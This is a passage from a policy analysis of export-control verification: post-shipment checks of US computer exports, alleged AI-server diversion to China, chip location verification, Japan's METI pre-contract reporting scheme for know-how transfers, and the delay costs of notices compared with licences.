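With a detection rate of 40 percent, a false-alarm rate of 3.5 percent and an escalation rate of 10.8 percent, the estimated share of risky buyers is 20 percent, as in the case with many risky buyers. Epidemiologists make the same correction when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The estimate becomes unreliable when the detection rate is close to the false-alarm rate, because reviewers' objections then depend very little on whether the buyer is risky.

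How well the test results reflect real performance depends on how realistic the tests are. Reviewers get much of what they know about real buyers from intelligence files, and a fictitious company has no files unless someone plants them too. Testers may also invent cruder disguises than a weapons programme would use. Reviewers who detect 90 percent of the planted cases may therefore do much worse against a patient adversary. A poor result is easier to interpret, since an agency that misses obvious warning signs is unlikely to catch subtle ones.

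Officials can also compare old notices with intelligence that arrives later. Suppose that over the following five years, intelligence services confirm that 40 of the buyers in the 938 notices were doing weapons work at the time. If reviewers had escalated the sales to 16 of those buyers, the estimated detection rate would be 40 percent. This requires little more than an archive of notices that officials can search by buyer name, alias or address.

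The estimate will tend to overstate how well the reviewers did. An objection draws attention to a buyer, so intelligence services are more likely to investigate buyers the reviewers already suspected and less likely to confirm the ones they missed. The officials doing the matching should also record when each piece of information became available. Suppose reviewers in 1998 missed that a missile institute owned a trading company. Better searching could have prevented the mistake if the ownership was already in the files, but not if an agent discovered it in 2003.

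GAO's comparison of escalated notices with earlier unlicensed shipments was a limited form of this matching, but it tested the companies' judgement and gave no information about sales that the agencies released. Commerce's site visits came closer, turning up two computers that a distributor had apparently sold on to a military user. But a few such cases cannot be used to calculate a rate unless we know how officials chose which machines to visit and how much they could learn from a visit.

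All three methods start from a notice, so they cannot find transfers that nobody reported. To find these, officials can compare notices with customs declarations, manufacturers' sales records and the equipment that turns up in foreign laboratories. Drug authorities face a similar problem when traffickers use unlisted chemicals to avoid controls, so INCB runs a voluntary version of its notice system for unlisted chemicals, through which 66 importing governments regularly receive notices. Export control officials could similarly ask manufacturers for occasional data on sales just below the threshold. A sudden rise in such sales to one country after a threshold takes effect would suggest that buyers are avoiding review, even if every notice looks harmless.

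## Checking what was released

Agencies released a computer based on the sale described in the notice, but that description could stop being true after delivery. A bank could sell its old machine to a dealer, a university could give a login to a missile institute in another city, and a weather service could start running somebody else's calculations at night. Some buyers planned this from the start and others got an offer later, so even reviewers with perfect intelligence on the buyer could release a machine that ended up in weapons work.

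The law that created the notices therefore also required Commerce to carry out a post-shipment verification of every computer above 2,000 MTOPS exported from the United States to a tier 3 country on or after 18 November 1997, with or without a licence. The law set no deadline for the visits.

### What inspectors do on site

According to GAO, Commerce's inspectors were either commercial officers already posted to American embassies and consulates or enforcement agents from the United States. The agents usually travelled in pairs for two or three weeks, during which they also checked prospective buyers and explained the export rules to local businesses.

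Suppose such a pair visits the weather institute that bought the 3,500 MTOPS computer in the earlier example. Under Commerce's guidelines, they read the serial number and, if they can, find out whether anyone has upgraded the machine. If the institute has passed it on, they ask for the new holder's address, telephone number and contact person. They compare the machine's actual use with the use the exporter stated, and ask who can log on from outside and why.

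They also look at the building. A locked computer room is normal, but security that seems too strict for a civilian site is a warning sign. So is any indication that a military organisation owns or runs the place, or that the institute helps to design, make, store, test or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

Commerce rates the check favourable if the inspectors saw the computer and found nothing inconsistent with the licence or licence exception. If the actual use differs from the declared use, the check is unfavourable and may lead to an investigation.

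Inspectors can check the computer's serial number and address themselves, but they depend on their hosts for most other information. A computer running weather forecasts during the visit may have been simulating nuclear warheads the week before. In testimony from May 2000, published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, GAO concluded that the visits were important for detecting and deterring physical diversion but, as inspectors traditionally carried them out, did not verify end use. Remote access is particularly hard to catch because the computer stays at the location given in the notice.

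### The first year of visits

Exporters shipped 390 covered computers in the first year, to 17 November 1998. Commerce completed checks on 104 of them, or 27 percent.

| Destination | Exported | Checked | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| 14 others | 35 | 9 | 26% |
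| Total | 390 | 104 | 27% |

The Chinese government, citing sovereignty, refused visits to the 105 machines that arrived before June 1998. That month, Commerce and China's trade ministry made a non-binding agreement that allowed visits under certain conditions. Another 82 machines shipped after the agreement did not meet those conditions because they had no end-user certificate from the Chinese authorities. American rules did not yet require exporters to get one. Commerce published that requirement in January 1999, and it applied only to machines shipped after 11 February. Requests to visit the remaining three machines were pending.

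Chinese policy accounts for a little over half of the visits not made in China, and Commerce's delay in changing its own rules for most of the others. Commerce told GAO that trying to visit the older machines in China would be futile and a poor use of its staff. GAO replied that the law made no exception for those machines.

Outside China, Commerce had checked about half of the machines and had planned or requested visits to most of the rest. Its agents made two trips to Russia and one each to Israel, Egypt and India during the fiscal year. They made none to China, which was the destination for more than half of the notices and more than half of the escalations.

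### What 104 favourable results are worth

Commerce told Congress that all 104 completed checks were favourable. It had also found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military end user, in violation of American rules, but it counted that check as unfinished because it was still investigating. Both computers appear among the 286 not yet verified. GAO does not name the country, but its table narrows it to Israel, Egypt or the United Arab Emirates.

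The perfect score is therefore partly due to how results were recorded, because a file closed at once after a good result but stayed open after a bad one. If the two machines count as failures, the failure rate is 2 in 106, or 1.9 percent.

Even so, 104 good results would be informative if inspectors had picked the machines at random and could recognise every diversion. If the failure rate is *q*, the chance that all 104 pass is (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁴. At a failure rate of 3 percent, that chance is about 4 percent, so the true rate would be below about 3 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. With two failures in 106, the upper limit rises to just under 6 percent.

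Commerce's visits support neither limit, because all but one of the Chinese machines had no chance of being in the sample. One good result is almost no evidence about the other 190. By the same formula, it is compatible with a failure rate in China of up to 95 percent. If buyers had diverted 20 percent of the machines in China and 1.9 percent of those elsewhere, the overall rate would be about 11 percent, and the single Chinese check would still have had a four in five chance of a good result.

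If one trip covered several machines at the same company, the visits were also not independent, since an honest company would pass several times. A favourable rating can miss a change of use, so even a random sample would have set an upper bound only on the failures inspectors can see.

### Whether anyone could check every machine

Commerce objected to the mandate itself. It said the visits took staff away from investigations and other enforcement work, and that checking every machine would soon become impossible as computers grew faster and cheaper. When GAO asked for evidence, Commerce could not name any other check it had dropped for lack of staff, and it had no analysis of when checking every machine would become impossible.

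GAO correctly noted that the analysis was missing, but Commerce was probably right about the trend. Inspectors still had to visit computers above 2,000 MTOPS after the notice threshold rose. Single chips had already passed that speed, so inspectors would soon have had to travel abroad to check desktop computers.

Random sampling would have solved part of the problem. The precision of an estimate depends mainly on the number of checks, so 104 random visits with no failures put an upper limit of about 3 percent on the failure rate whether companies ship 390 machines or 39,000. But deterrence weakens with that growth, because a buyer's chance of a visit falls from 27 percent to about 0.3 percent. A government that also wants to deter diversion has to add visits to the buyers it suspects, and it should keep those results separate from the random ones.

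### American end-use checks today

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, of which 1,786 were post-shipment verifications. Officers stationed at embassies and consulates carried out about 88 percent of the checks. The checks cover all kinds of controlled goods. Specialists in Washington choose which checks to make by looking for risk in shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports.

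BIS now rates a check "unverified", rather than favourable or unfavourable, when inspectors cannot complete the visit because, for example, the buyer refuses to cooperate or nobody can find it. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) gives the results of 676 checks related mainly to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. BIS rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified.

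BIS cited the nearly 20 percent that were not favourable as a sign that its checks were effective. Most of these were unverified, meaning inspectors had not established what happened to the goods. An unverified result is still useful, but only if BIS acts on it, since a buyer that cannot be found is a good reason to refuse the next sale. BIS had failed to put 15 of the 94 on its internal watch list, and in one case it took 706 days to do so.

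These results also can't show how common diversion is, because BIS picked shipments that looked risky. The auditors found no consistent method behind the choices. One specialist searched the past 12 months of transactions, another went back five years, and none of the eight had carried out a risk assessment. The State Department's checks on weapons exports have the same limitation, since officials who look for problem cases should find more of them than a random sample would contain. Fewer than a third of the cases it closed in fiscal year 2025 were unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense export checks find compliance improvements*, compared with Commerce's 104 out of 104.

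China is still thinly covered. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026) counts 642 post-shipment verifications selected for China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, against 9.3 million exports, or about seven per 100,000. This rate makes coverage look worse than it was, because most American exports are outside BIS's jurisdiction or harmless, as BIS had said in objecting to the May audit. GAO's 27 percent, by contrast, was a share of computers that the law specifically required Commerce to visit.

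Of the 642 checks, 99 were still open when the auditors looked. Inspectors had never carried out 23 of them, which covered goods worth $1.75 million, and BIS had failed to close the other 76 on time. Half of those had been open for more than a year. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, because their case system could not send reminders and somebody had to look up each file by hand.

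BIS had only 11 export control officers and one analyst abroad during the period of the Russia audit, though Congress has since funded more. The auditors asked BIS to determine how many high-risk shipments it should check. BIS refused, saying that an arbitrary number would push staff to rush. The auditors replied that BIS already set annual targets for checks. Outsiders may not learn much more soon, although an August 2025 law requires BIS to report each year to congressional committees on end-use checks involving companies on two of its restricted lists (Akin Gump, *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*, 2025).

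### AI servers that went elsewhere

The largest alleged diversion of AI chips involves an inspection that went wrong. Fortune (2026) reported that federal agents arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, in March 2026. Prosecutors charged him and two other men with conspiring to send Super Micro servers containing restricted chips to China. Fox News' *Feds charge 3 in $2.5b scheme to smuggle US AI tech* put the total at $2.5 billion, including $510 million within a few weeks of 2025. A company in Southeast Asia allegedly ordered the servers as if for itself and shipped them on in unmarked boxes.

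Prosecutors say the group kept non-working replica servers in the company's warehouses for auditors to find. According to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the Commerce Department carried out a post-shipment verification in December 2025. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* reports that the inspector saw only replicas because the real servers were already in China.

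One of the three, Ting-Wei Sun, has pleaded guilty, while Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The third was still at large at the time of the indictment. Super Micro is not a defendant and says the alleged conduct broke its rules.

If the allegation is true, the visit failed at what inspectors are supposed to do best, which is confirming that a machine is where it should be. With billions of dollars at stake for the buyer, the inspector needed to switch on a server and test it rather than just read labels. An unannounced visit would also have helped, but BIS ordinarily tells the foreign government or the company that a check is coming, and American officials have no right to enter a warehouse abroad unannounced.

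Other cases point to the same route through third countries. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, from September 2025, cites a Financial Times investigation that traced $1 billion of Nvidia chips to China over three months, and fraud charges against three men in Singapore. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that shell companies or distributors usually imported the chips legally and then re-exported them. Later that year, American prosecutors brought charges over more than $160 million of Nvidia processors. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports that agents arrested the owner of a California technology company in October 2026 over servers worth more than $300 million.

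*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that American authorities are also investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, over allegations that it helped restricted chips reach China. Megaspeed says it complies with the export rules.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. By October 2026, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), the company was calling the diversion that authorities and reporters had found insignificant compared with China's existing computing capacity. The known cases don't show how large the problem is, because they include only schemes that somebody noticed, but one scheme alone was worth $2.5 billion, which is hard to describe as minor.

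### Chips that report their location

Inspectors could skip much of this work if chips could prove their location. In the method Transformer describes, a server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. The delay limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 5 milliseconds has covered at most 1,000 kilometres round trip, and the chip is within 500 kilometres of the server. A chip in Shenzhen could not reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur that fast. Its owner can make the chip seem farther away by adding delay, but cannot make it seem nearer. A replica could not produce the proof unless someone copied the secret key from the real chip.

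An honest owner's chip may also appear too far away if its connection is slow, and a chip that is unplugged or behind a strict firewall sends no response. Officials would therefore need a default rule here too, for whether a missing response leads to a visit, a penalty or no action. Location checks also share the main weakness of the visits, because even a chip that passes would not show who is using it or for what.

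Nvidia has built a version of this called Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in December 2025. The software can estimate a chip's position from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. It was optional at first, but on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require it at some overseas cloud companies that specialise in AI, so that Commerce could audit where their chips are. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 processors and that Nvidia will also visit customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not said how it will enforce the requirement or what happens to customers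 who don't comply.

Congress may require a check of this kind. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct Commerce to require a mechanism on exported AI chips that can reveal illegal diversion. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed it in March 2026 as untested and possibly unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him that they could provide such a mechanism. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Nvidia's announcement of 30 November suggests that engineering was never the main obstacle. China may be a larger obstacle, because its cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could serve as back doors, which Nvidia denies.

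Commerce could comply with the bill without requiring chips that report their location. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, under which "periodic on-site audits" also count as a security mechanism. Commerce would choose among the options and have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman, who says she has no legal training, objects that audits must be random or at very short notice, because buyers can otherwise move incriminating equipment beforehand. The Super Micro allegations support her objection. If Commerce required only announced visits, it would be relying on the method that the replicas allegedly defeated.

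Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed by 4 December 2026 to put the bill into the annual defence package. Both chambers still had to pass the package, which they have done every year for half a century. Even if passed, the act would not give officials the power to switch off a diverted chip they found. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced processors to have a licence to run and to verify that licence before connecting.

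## Reporting transfers of know-how before the contract

Transfers of know-how are harder to detect than transfers of hardware. An inspector can check whether a server is missing, and a manufacturer can build a chip that reports its location. But when a company e-mails a process recipe to a foreign factory, the company still has the recipe, nothing passes through customs, and the factory can make unlimited copies.

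A government also has less chance to correct a mistake with know-how than with goods. When officials learn that a buyer has put imported computers to military use, they can refuse the next shipment and the spare parts. But a factory that has learned to make a component may no longer need its supplier. An advisory council to the Japanese government drew this contrast in the April 2024 report that led to Japan's reporting scheme, according to *日本の安全保障貿易管理・経済安全保障政策の動向* (2025) by the Center for Information on Security Trade Control (CISTEC), Japan's trade-control association.

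The military use may come years later, under an owner nobody had considered. CISTEC recalls that, more than ten years ago, a foreign company bought a leading Japanese maker of industrial moulds, and a company from a third country then bought the foreign company. People in the field say the second purchase greatly improved that third country's mould-making. Even a thorough investigation of the first buyer could have missed the eventual user.

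Much technology leakage happens through ordinary business. *経済安全保障の観点からの技術流出対策について* (2025), a set of slides from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), warns that technology can leak without theft when companies legally move production abroad, lose staff to a rival or accept a takeover.

Governments therefore have good reason to review know-how before a company transfers it, and preferably before the company signs a contract. Until it signs, the company can still change what it shares, with whom and on what terms.

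### From the report to the inform notice

Japan has required reports of planned know-how transfers since 30 December 2024. METI's *技術管理強化のための官民対話スキーム* (2025), an overview of the scheme, describes three steps. The company files a one-page report before it signs the contract. It then discusses with officials how to protect the technology. If the officials still fear a leak, METI can send an inform notice, which obliges the company to apply for a licence. METI aims to decide within 30 days of the report whether to send a notice.

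The form is short because METI needs it only to start talks with the company. Officials can then tell the company what they know about its partner, how technology leaked from other firms and which safeguards worked for them. The company may agree to restrict access to its core technology, renegotiate terms or take a larger stake in the foreign venture.

METI also accepts that rules alone won't solve every case, since a company in financial trouble may be unable to avoid a transfer. Officials can then consider subsidies or regulatory relief. The American agencies reviewing computer notices in 1998 could only object or allow the sale.

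METI's division for the industry concerned talks to the company, while its trade control department receives the report and checks how far the talks have got before METI decides whether to issue an inform notice. A notice can follow failed talks, but METI says it may also issue one when both sides conclude that a licence with conditions would be the best way to protect the technology.

### What the duty covers

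Article 55-8 of the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act lets ministers demand reports, and METI used that power in a ministerial notification of October 2024. The amended text, METI's *貿易関係貿易外取引等に関する省令第十条第三項の規定に基づく重要管理対象技術を提供することを目的とする取引を行おうとする者に報告を求める事項* (2024), contains both the duty to report and the list of technologies it covers, so the ministry can extend the list without parliamentary approval.

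METI also widened its power to issue inform notices. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that the ministry may now require a licence because of a military risk that could develop over time. The amended ordinance refers to the risk that arises if the recipient fails to look after the information properly. Officials therefore don't have to show that the current recipient intends to make weapons.

A transfer needs a report only if the technology is on the list, concerns design or manufacture rather than use, and is going to a country that is not exempt. The 27 exempt countries are 21 European states, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Argentina. Transfers to China, Taiwan, India, Mexico and all of South-East Asia can therefore require a report.

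According to the ministry's questions and answers, METI's *「技術管理強化のための官民対話スキーム」に関するＱ＆Ａ* (2025), the form of the deal matters less than what the company hands over.

| Transfer to a country that is not exempt | Report needed? |
|---|---|
| Drawings for a joint venture or contract manufacturer | Yes |
| The same drawings for a wholly owned subsidiary | Yes |
| University research that passes on listed manufacturing know-how | Yes |
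| Licence to a published patent, with unpublished know-how or training | Usually |
| Licence to a published patent alone | No |
| Finished products made with the technology | No |
| Information solely for testing or quality assurance | No, if the risk is clearly low |
| Technology that already needs an export licence | No, the licence duty applies |

The distinction between the two patent licences makes sense because documents alone are often not enough to reproduce a process. The recipient may also need an engineer to explain why a furnace has to cool slowly or how to recognise a bad batch. The company can still decide whether to send that engineer, even though the patent is public.

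A company has to report before signing the contract that commits it to provide the technology. A confidentiality agreement signed at the start of negotiations doesn't normally count as that contract, but it does if the company starts handing over listed know-how under it.

The penalty for not reporting is small. *Japan Adds Permanent Magnets, Perovskite Solar Cells and Six More Items* (Hamamoto, 2026), an article from a firm that sells export-compliance software, gives the maximum as six months in prison or a fine of 500,000 yen (a few thousand dollars). Providing technology without a required licence can bring up to seven years in prison and a fine of up to 20 million yen. A company can be fined up to 700 million yen for this, or five times the value of what it provided if that is more. METI says it will respond to a missed report with guidance first and penalise only serious cases, such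 as a company that shows no intention of improving.

The fine hardly deters a company with a large contract at stake. The lenient approach may still bring in more reports, because a company that discovers an old omission has little to fear from admitting it. But leniency will do little about a company that deliberately fails to report.

### A list that grows twice a year

METI says it chooses technologies that other countries want and in which Japan is indispensable or holds an advantage. It started with ten technologies and has added more three times.

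| In force from | Technologies added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2024 | Multilayer ceramic capacitors, acoustic wave filters, copper foil for circuit boards, dielectric film, barium titanate powder, carbon fibre, silicon carbide fibre, photoresists, metal targets for chip wiring, electron microscopes | 10 |
| 9 June 2025 | Magnetic sensors, titanium sponge, battery binders, solid electrolytes, screw designs for machines that make battery separators | 15 |
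| 14 January 2026 | Quantum dots, light-emitting materials for OLED displays, retardation film, flexible endoscopes | 19 |
| 16 August 2026 | Solder resist, gallium nitride substrates, permanent magnets, perovskite solar cells, X-ray scintillators | 24 |

METI's *輸出貿易管理令等の改正の概要について* (2025) confirms the January date. METI's *経済安全保障の観点からの技術流出対策について* (2026), a set of slides from March, lists the five most recent additions, which the ministry was then still consulting on. Hamamoto found them in the notification METI issued on 16 June, but he counts eight new items, for a total of 27. For example, he lists film and liquid solder resist separately, and he counts the laser machines used to make perovskite cells as their own item.

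Many entries have technical limits. The endoscope entry covers only instruments with a tip of up to 16 millimetres that also meet one of three optical criteria, such as more than two million pixels. The entry for permanent magnets has no such limit, so a company has to report know-how for simple magnets as well as advanced ones.

METI has explained the military risk of the first technologies in general terms. Electronic components could be used in weapons and military communications, and carbon fibre in fighter aircraft and missiles. The military link is less obvious for retardation film, which adjusts light in a display. Hamamoto found no published reasons for the August 2026 choices. A list based on Japan's industrial lead will tend to include technologies whose loss would hurt Japanese manufacturers, whether or not they have military uses. Outsiders can't easily tell how much weight METI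 gives to military risk and how much to protecting industry.

The frequent changes also make the duty easy to miss. Hamamoto notes that at the end of July 2026, METI's page on the scheme still linked to the list of 19. According to the April 2025 Q&A, solder resist needed no report, although it would need one from 16 August. METI doesn't ask companies to change their internal export procedures for the scheme, so a firm that relies on those procedures may have no step for checking whether it must report.

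### Moving capacitor production to a joint venture

Suppose a Japanese manufacturer wants to produce multilayer ceramic capacitors in Vietnam. These components store small amounts of electric charge in stacked layers of ceramic and metal, and they are the first item on METI's list. The manufacturer and a Vietnamese electronics company would each own half of the new venture. Vietnam is not exempt, and the venture can't make the capacitors without unpublished process know-how, so the manufacturer has to report the deal. (This assumes that the know-how is not among the more sensitive technologies that already need a licence.)

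In June 2026 the manufacturer contacts METI's Information Industry Division, which handles capacitors. It plans to sign the contract on 15 October. It files its report on 1 September, so it can expect a decision by about 1 October.

Officials tell the manufacturer that two of the partner's directors also run a company that supplies military radios, which the manufacturer did not know. After some discussion, the manufacturer changes the deal. It takes 70 percent of the venture instead of 50, which lets it appoint the managers who control access to the process data. It also keeps preparing the ceramic powder in Japan and ships it to Vietnam ready for use. The powder is a product, so these shipments need no report.

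The manufacturer also adopts precautions from METI's guidance on technology leaks. It uses code names for ingredients and suppliers, has its own technicians maintain the machines, and writes into the contract that it will take the production equipment back to Japan or have it scrapped if the venture closes. METI is satisfied and sends no inform notice.

If the partner had insisted on equal ownership and full access to the recipe, METI could have issued the notice. The manufacturer would then have had to apply for a licence, and METI could have refused it or attached conditions.

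If, three years later, the venture wants to double its output with the same process, the manufacturer doesn't need to file a new report. It probably does if the venture wants to make a smaller capacitor with better performance and the manufacturer has to send new drawings. The manufacturer could have avoided this second report by describing the planned upgrades in the first.

The Vietnamese venture might pass the original drawings to a contractor in another country. In answers quoted in CISTEC's *「技術管理強化のための官民対話スキーム」に関する改正貿易外省令、告示の公布について* (2024), METI explained that the duty covers transfers from Japan abroad and transfers inside Japan to non-residents. It would cover the new contract if the drawings came from the Japanese head office, but not if they came from the venture. The council was worried about this kind of onward transfer. The scheme can address it only through the first contract,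 for example with a clause that forbids the venture to share the drawings without the manufacturer's consent.

### What the trade-control association objected to

CISTEC commented on the draft rules in *「貿易関係貿易外取引等に関する省令の一部を改正する省令案等」に対する意見* (4 October 2024). It supported the aim but wanted firmer rules, and on one point asked for a stricter duty than METI had proposed.

The draft required companies to report before the contract but set no minimum time between the two. CISTEC pointed out that a company could report and then sign immediately, and suggested requiring the report at least 30 days before signing. METI replied that the 30 days were a guide for its own work and that the rules did not ban companies from providing the technology in the meantime. It said it would consider a fixed period when it next revised the scheme, because adding one now would make the rules stricter than the draft.

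The scheme's most serious legal gap is that the reporting rule doesn't make companies wait after they report. A company could report, sign the contract and send the drawings on the same day without breaking the rule. Both American procedures make the exporter wait before shipping. METI can still issue an inform notice after the contract is signed, but only if the company has not yet provided the technology.

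Most companies probably won't sign early, because doing so could commit them to deliver know-how they can't legally send, and they will need METI's goodwill for their next project. But the scheme relies on companies' caution here, and those most willing to sign early don't necessarily have the safest partners.

CISTEC also asked METI to confirm in writing when the talks had removed all concerns. Without written confirmation, a company might rely on an official's remark over the telephone and later learn that the trade control department disagreed. METI said it had not decided whether to confirm in writing, and in its April 2025 Q&A it promised only that officials would tell the company during the talks. A short letter would take METI little effort and would also record which safeguards the company had promised.

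A related complaint was that the legal text contains the duty to report and the power to demand a licence but not the dialogue, which is described only in explanatory slides. CISTEC feared that officials would change jobs, the slides would be forgotten and companies would be left with only the duty to report. It asked for a formal circular describing the whole procedure. METI promised clear information on its website and said it would keep considering a circular.

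Several objections concerned scope. CISTEC found the phrase "other business activities" too vague, and noted that a parent company may give its foreign factory technical help nearly every day, which would make reporting each instance impractical. METI's later answers help somewhat by allowing one report to cover planned upgrades and giving examples of low-risk contacts, such as factory tours open to any business partner.

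CISTEC had hoped METI would rule out sending inform notices to companies with unlisted technologies over risks that might develop later. METI refused to promise this. It might still require a licence if it learned of a worrying transfer by other means, although it would be careful to treat competitors fairly. Companies can therefore use the list to check when they must report, but not to rule out intervention by METI.

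The association's last major point was that foreign competitors might have the same technology. If Japan alone restrains its companies, a buyer can go to a rival in another country, and Japan loses the business without protecting anything. American computer makers made much the same argument in 1997. METI answered that it would approach other governments where necessary and could remove technologies from the list. METI's *経済安全保障政策に係るアップデート* (2026) reports some progress with other governments. In May 2026 Japan and the European Union agreed to work together on assessing and reducing the risks of technology transfers, though the agreement doesn't oblige European companies to report anything.

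### Whether the scheme works

METI appears to have published no count of reports, changed deals or inform notices. In its May 2026 update, it treats the scheme as something to apply more thoroughly and extend, but gives no figures for the scheme's results, so nobody outside the ministry can yet measure how effective it is.

The escalation rate, meaning the share of reports that lead to an inform notice, shows little about how many risky transfers officials catch. In Japan it would also leave out the cases in which officials persuaded a company to change its deal. Suppose two ministries each receive 100 reports, 12 of which describe deals that would leak dangerous know-how. The first persuades 11 of the companies to change their deals enough to remove the danger and sends an inform notice to the twelfth. The second accepts vague assurances from 11 and also sends one notice. Both have an escalation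 rate of 1 percent, but the second has let 11 dangerous transfers through.

Even a count of the reports would miss some cases. METI encourages companies to consult it at the planning stage, and says it may have reached a decision by the time the formal report arrives. A company that drops a risky deal after an early consultation never files a report, so fewer difficult cases will appear in the statistics if these consultations work well.

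The industry divisions know the technology and the companies, so they can suggest safeguards that a security official might not think of. But they also exist to help those companies prosper, and may be lenient when a large investment is at stake. Involving the trade control department in the decision reduces this risk somewhat, if the department examines the case itself rather than accepting the division's account.

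Compulsory reporting fixes one weakness of voluntary consultation. CISTEC describes how, under Japan's older catch-all controls, some exporters asked METI for advice and received an inform notice as a result, while competitors who never asked avoided one. This put careful companies at a disadvantage. Everyone now has to report transfers of listed technologies, so companies can no longer legally gain an advantage by staying silent.

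METI could make the scheme much easier to judge by publishing annual totals for early consultations, reports, deals changed, deals abandoned and inform notices. Totals would not identify a company, though figures for each technology might, because some of these products have few makers. METI should also check, a few years later, whether companies kept their promises. Many countries' public company registers show who owns a joint venture, but METI would have to visit to find out whether the venture's engineers can open a protected file, and its three-step procedure doesn't include visits.

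### South Korea's test of who paid

South Korea has instead based the level of control on who funded the research. Its Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology, passed in 2006, lets the government designate "national core technologies" whose loss abroad could seriously harm national security or the economy. A company that developed such a technology with state research funds has needed the industry minister's approval to sell or transfer it abroad. A company that paid for the research itself has only had to report the export beforehand, although the minister could still order the export stopped if it threatened national security.

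The funding test has some practical appeal because a company can usually check its own records to see whether it took public money, which is easier than predicting who will use a process in ten years. A government also has a stronger claim to decide what happens to a technology that taxpayers paid for.

The test is a poor measure of danger, though. Two companies may have nearly identical processes, one developed with a grant and the other without, and a foreign army would gain as much from either. The test also becomes harder to apply as a technology develops. If a company received a small grant for an early version and then spent its own money on improvements for 15 years, somebody has to decide whether the current process still counts as state-funded.

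Japan's rule applies regardless of who paid. It depends on the technology, the destination and what the company hands over, which are all closer to the actual risk. The Korean law is stronger once officials have decided that a transfer is dangerous, because the minister could prohibit a reported export outright, whereas METI's inform notice only starts a licence application that officials must then decide. Korea's approval route also closes the gap that CISTEC found in the Japanese scheme, because a company that needs approval can't lawfully send the drawings on the day it files.

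## Cost and protection compared with licensing every transfer

Requiring approval for a transfer instead of a report makes harmless exporters wait longer but gives officials a better chance to stop dangerous transfers. The computer sales of 1998 and early 1999 are a good test of whether the added protection is worth the delay, because GAO counted them and Commerce stated roughly how long a licence took.

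### Four designs for the same sales

Suppose the American government had to apply a single rule to all 938 sales that exporters notified.

| Design | Who waits | What officials learn | When they can still stop the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exporter's own judgement | Nobody, unless the exporter decides it needs a licence | What exporters volunteer and investigators find | Before shipment, if they happen to hear of it |
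| Report after the fact | Nobody | Every reported sale, with the actual recipient | Too late for this shipment, but they can block the next |
| Notify-then-review | Every exporter briefly, escalated ones much longer | Every reported plan, including deals that fall through | Until the review window closes |
| Licence for everything | Every exporter | Every plan submitted, with supporting documents | Until they approve it, and they can attach conditions |

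Reporting a sale after the fact requires little more than paperwork from exporters. If officials recognise the buyer in a report as a weapons laboratory, they can block further sales of machines and spare parts to it, and can prosecute a seller who knew what the buyer was. They can't count on getting the computer back. Russia, for example, refused to return IBM's machines.

### How much waiting a notice saves

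According to Commerce's report on the 1998 controls, licence approvals for tier 3 countries routinely took more than 90 days. If all 938 sales had needed licences, at 90 days each, exporters would have waited a combined 84,420 days. Under the notice rule, they waited ten days for each of the 938 notices (9,380 days) and another 90 for each of the 101 escalated ones (9,090 days), or 18,470 days. The notice rule therefore cut the total wait by 65,950 days, or 78 percent, and the average wait from 90 days to about 20.

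With a 30-day window, the total wait rises to 37,230 days and the saving falls to 56 percent. The window would have to reach about 80 days before notices delayed exporters as much as licences do.

These totals assume that every notice took the full ten days and that every escalated sale took another 90. Many escalated applications were returned undecided sooner than that, and exporters who gave up never got a decision. The totals also assume that 938 extra applications would not have slowed licensing. That is plausible because Commerce was already processing 10,000 to 12,000 applications a year, as Gary Milhollin told the House Armed Services Committee.

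A more serious problem is that, by William Reinsch's estimate, exporters shipped only a quarter to a third as many computers as they gave notice of. If the days saved were spread evenly, only about 16,000 to 22,000 of them came from sales that went ahead.

If a machine takes 30 days to build and the exporter files on the first day, a released notice causes no delay under either a 10-day or a 30-day window. The 101 escalated sales would cause 7,070 days of delay under the 10-day window and 9,090 under the 30-day window, compared with 56,280 if every sale needed a licence. A government can therefore give reviewers 30 days with little added delay when goods are made to order, but not when a dealer sells them from stock.

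### How long licences take today

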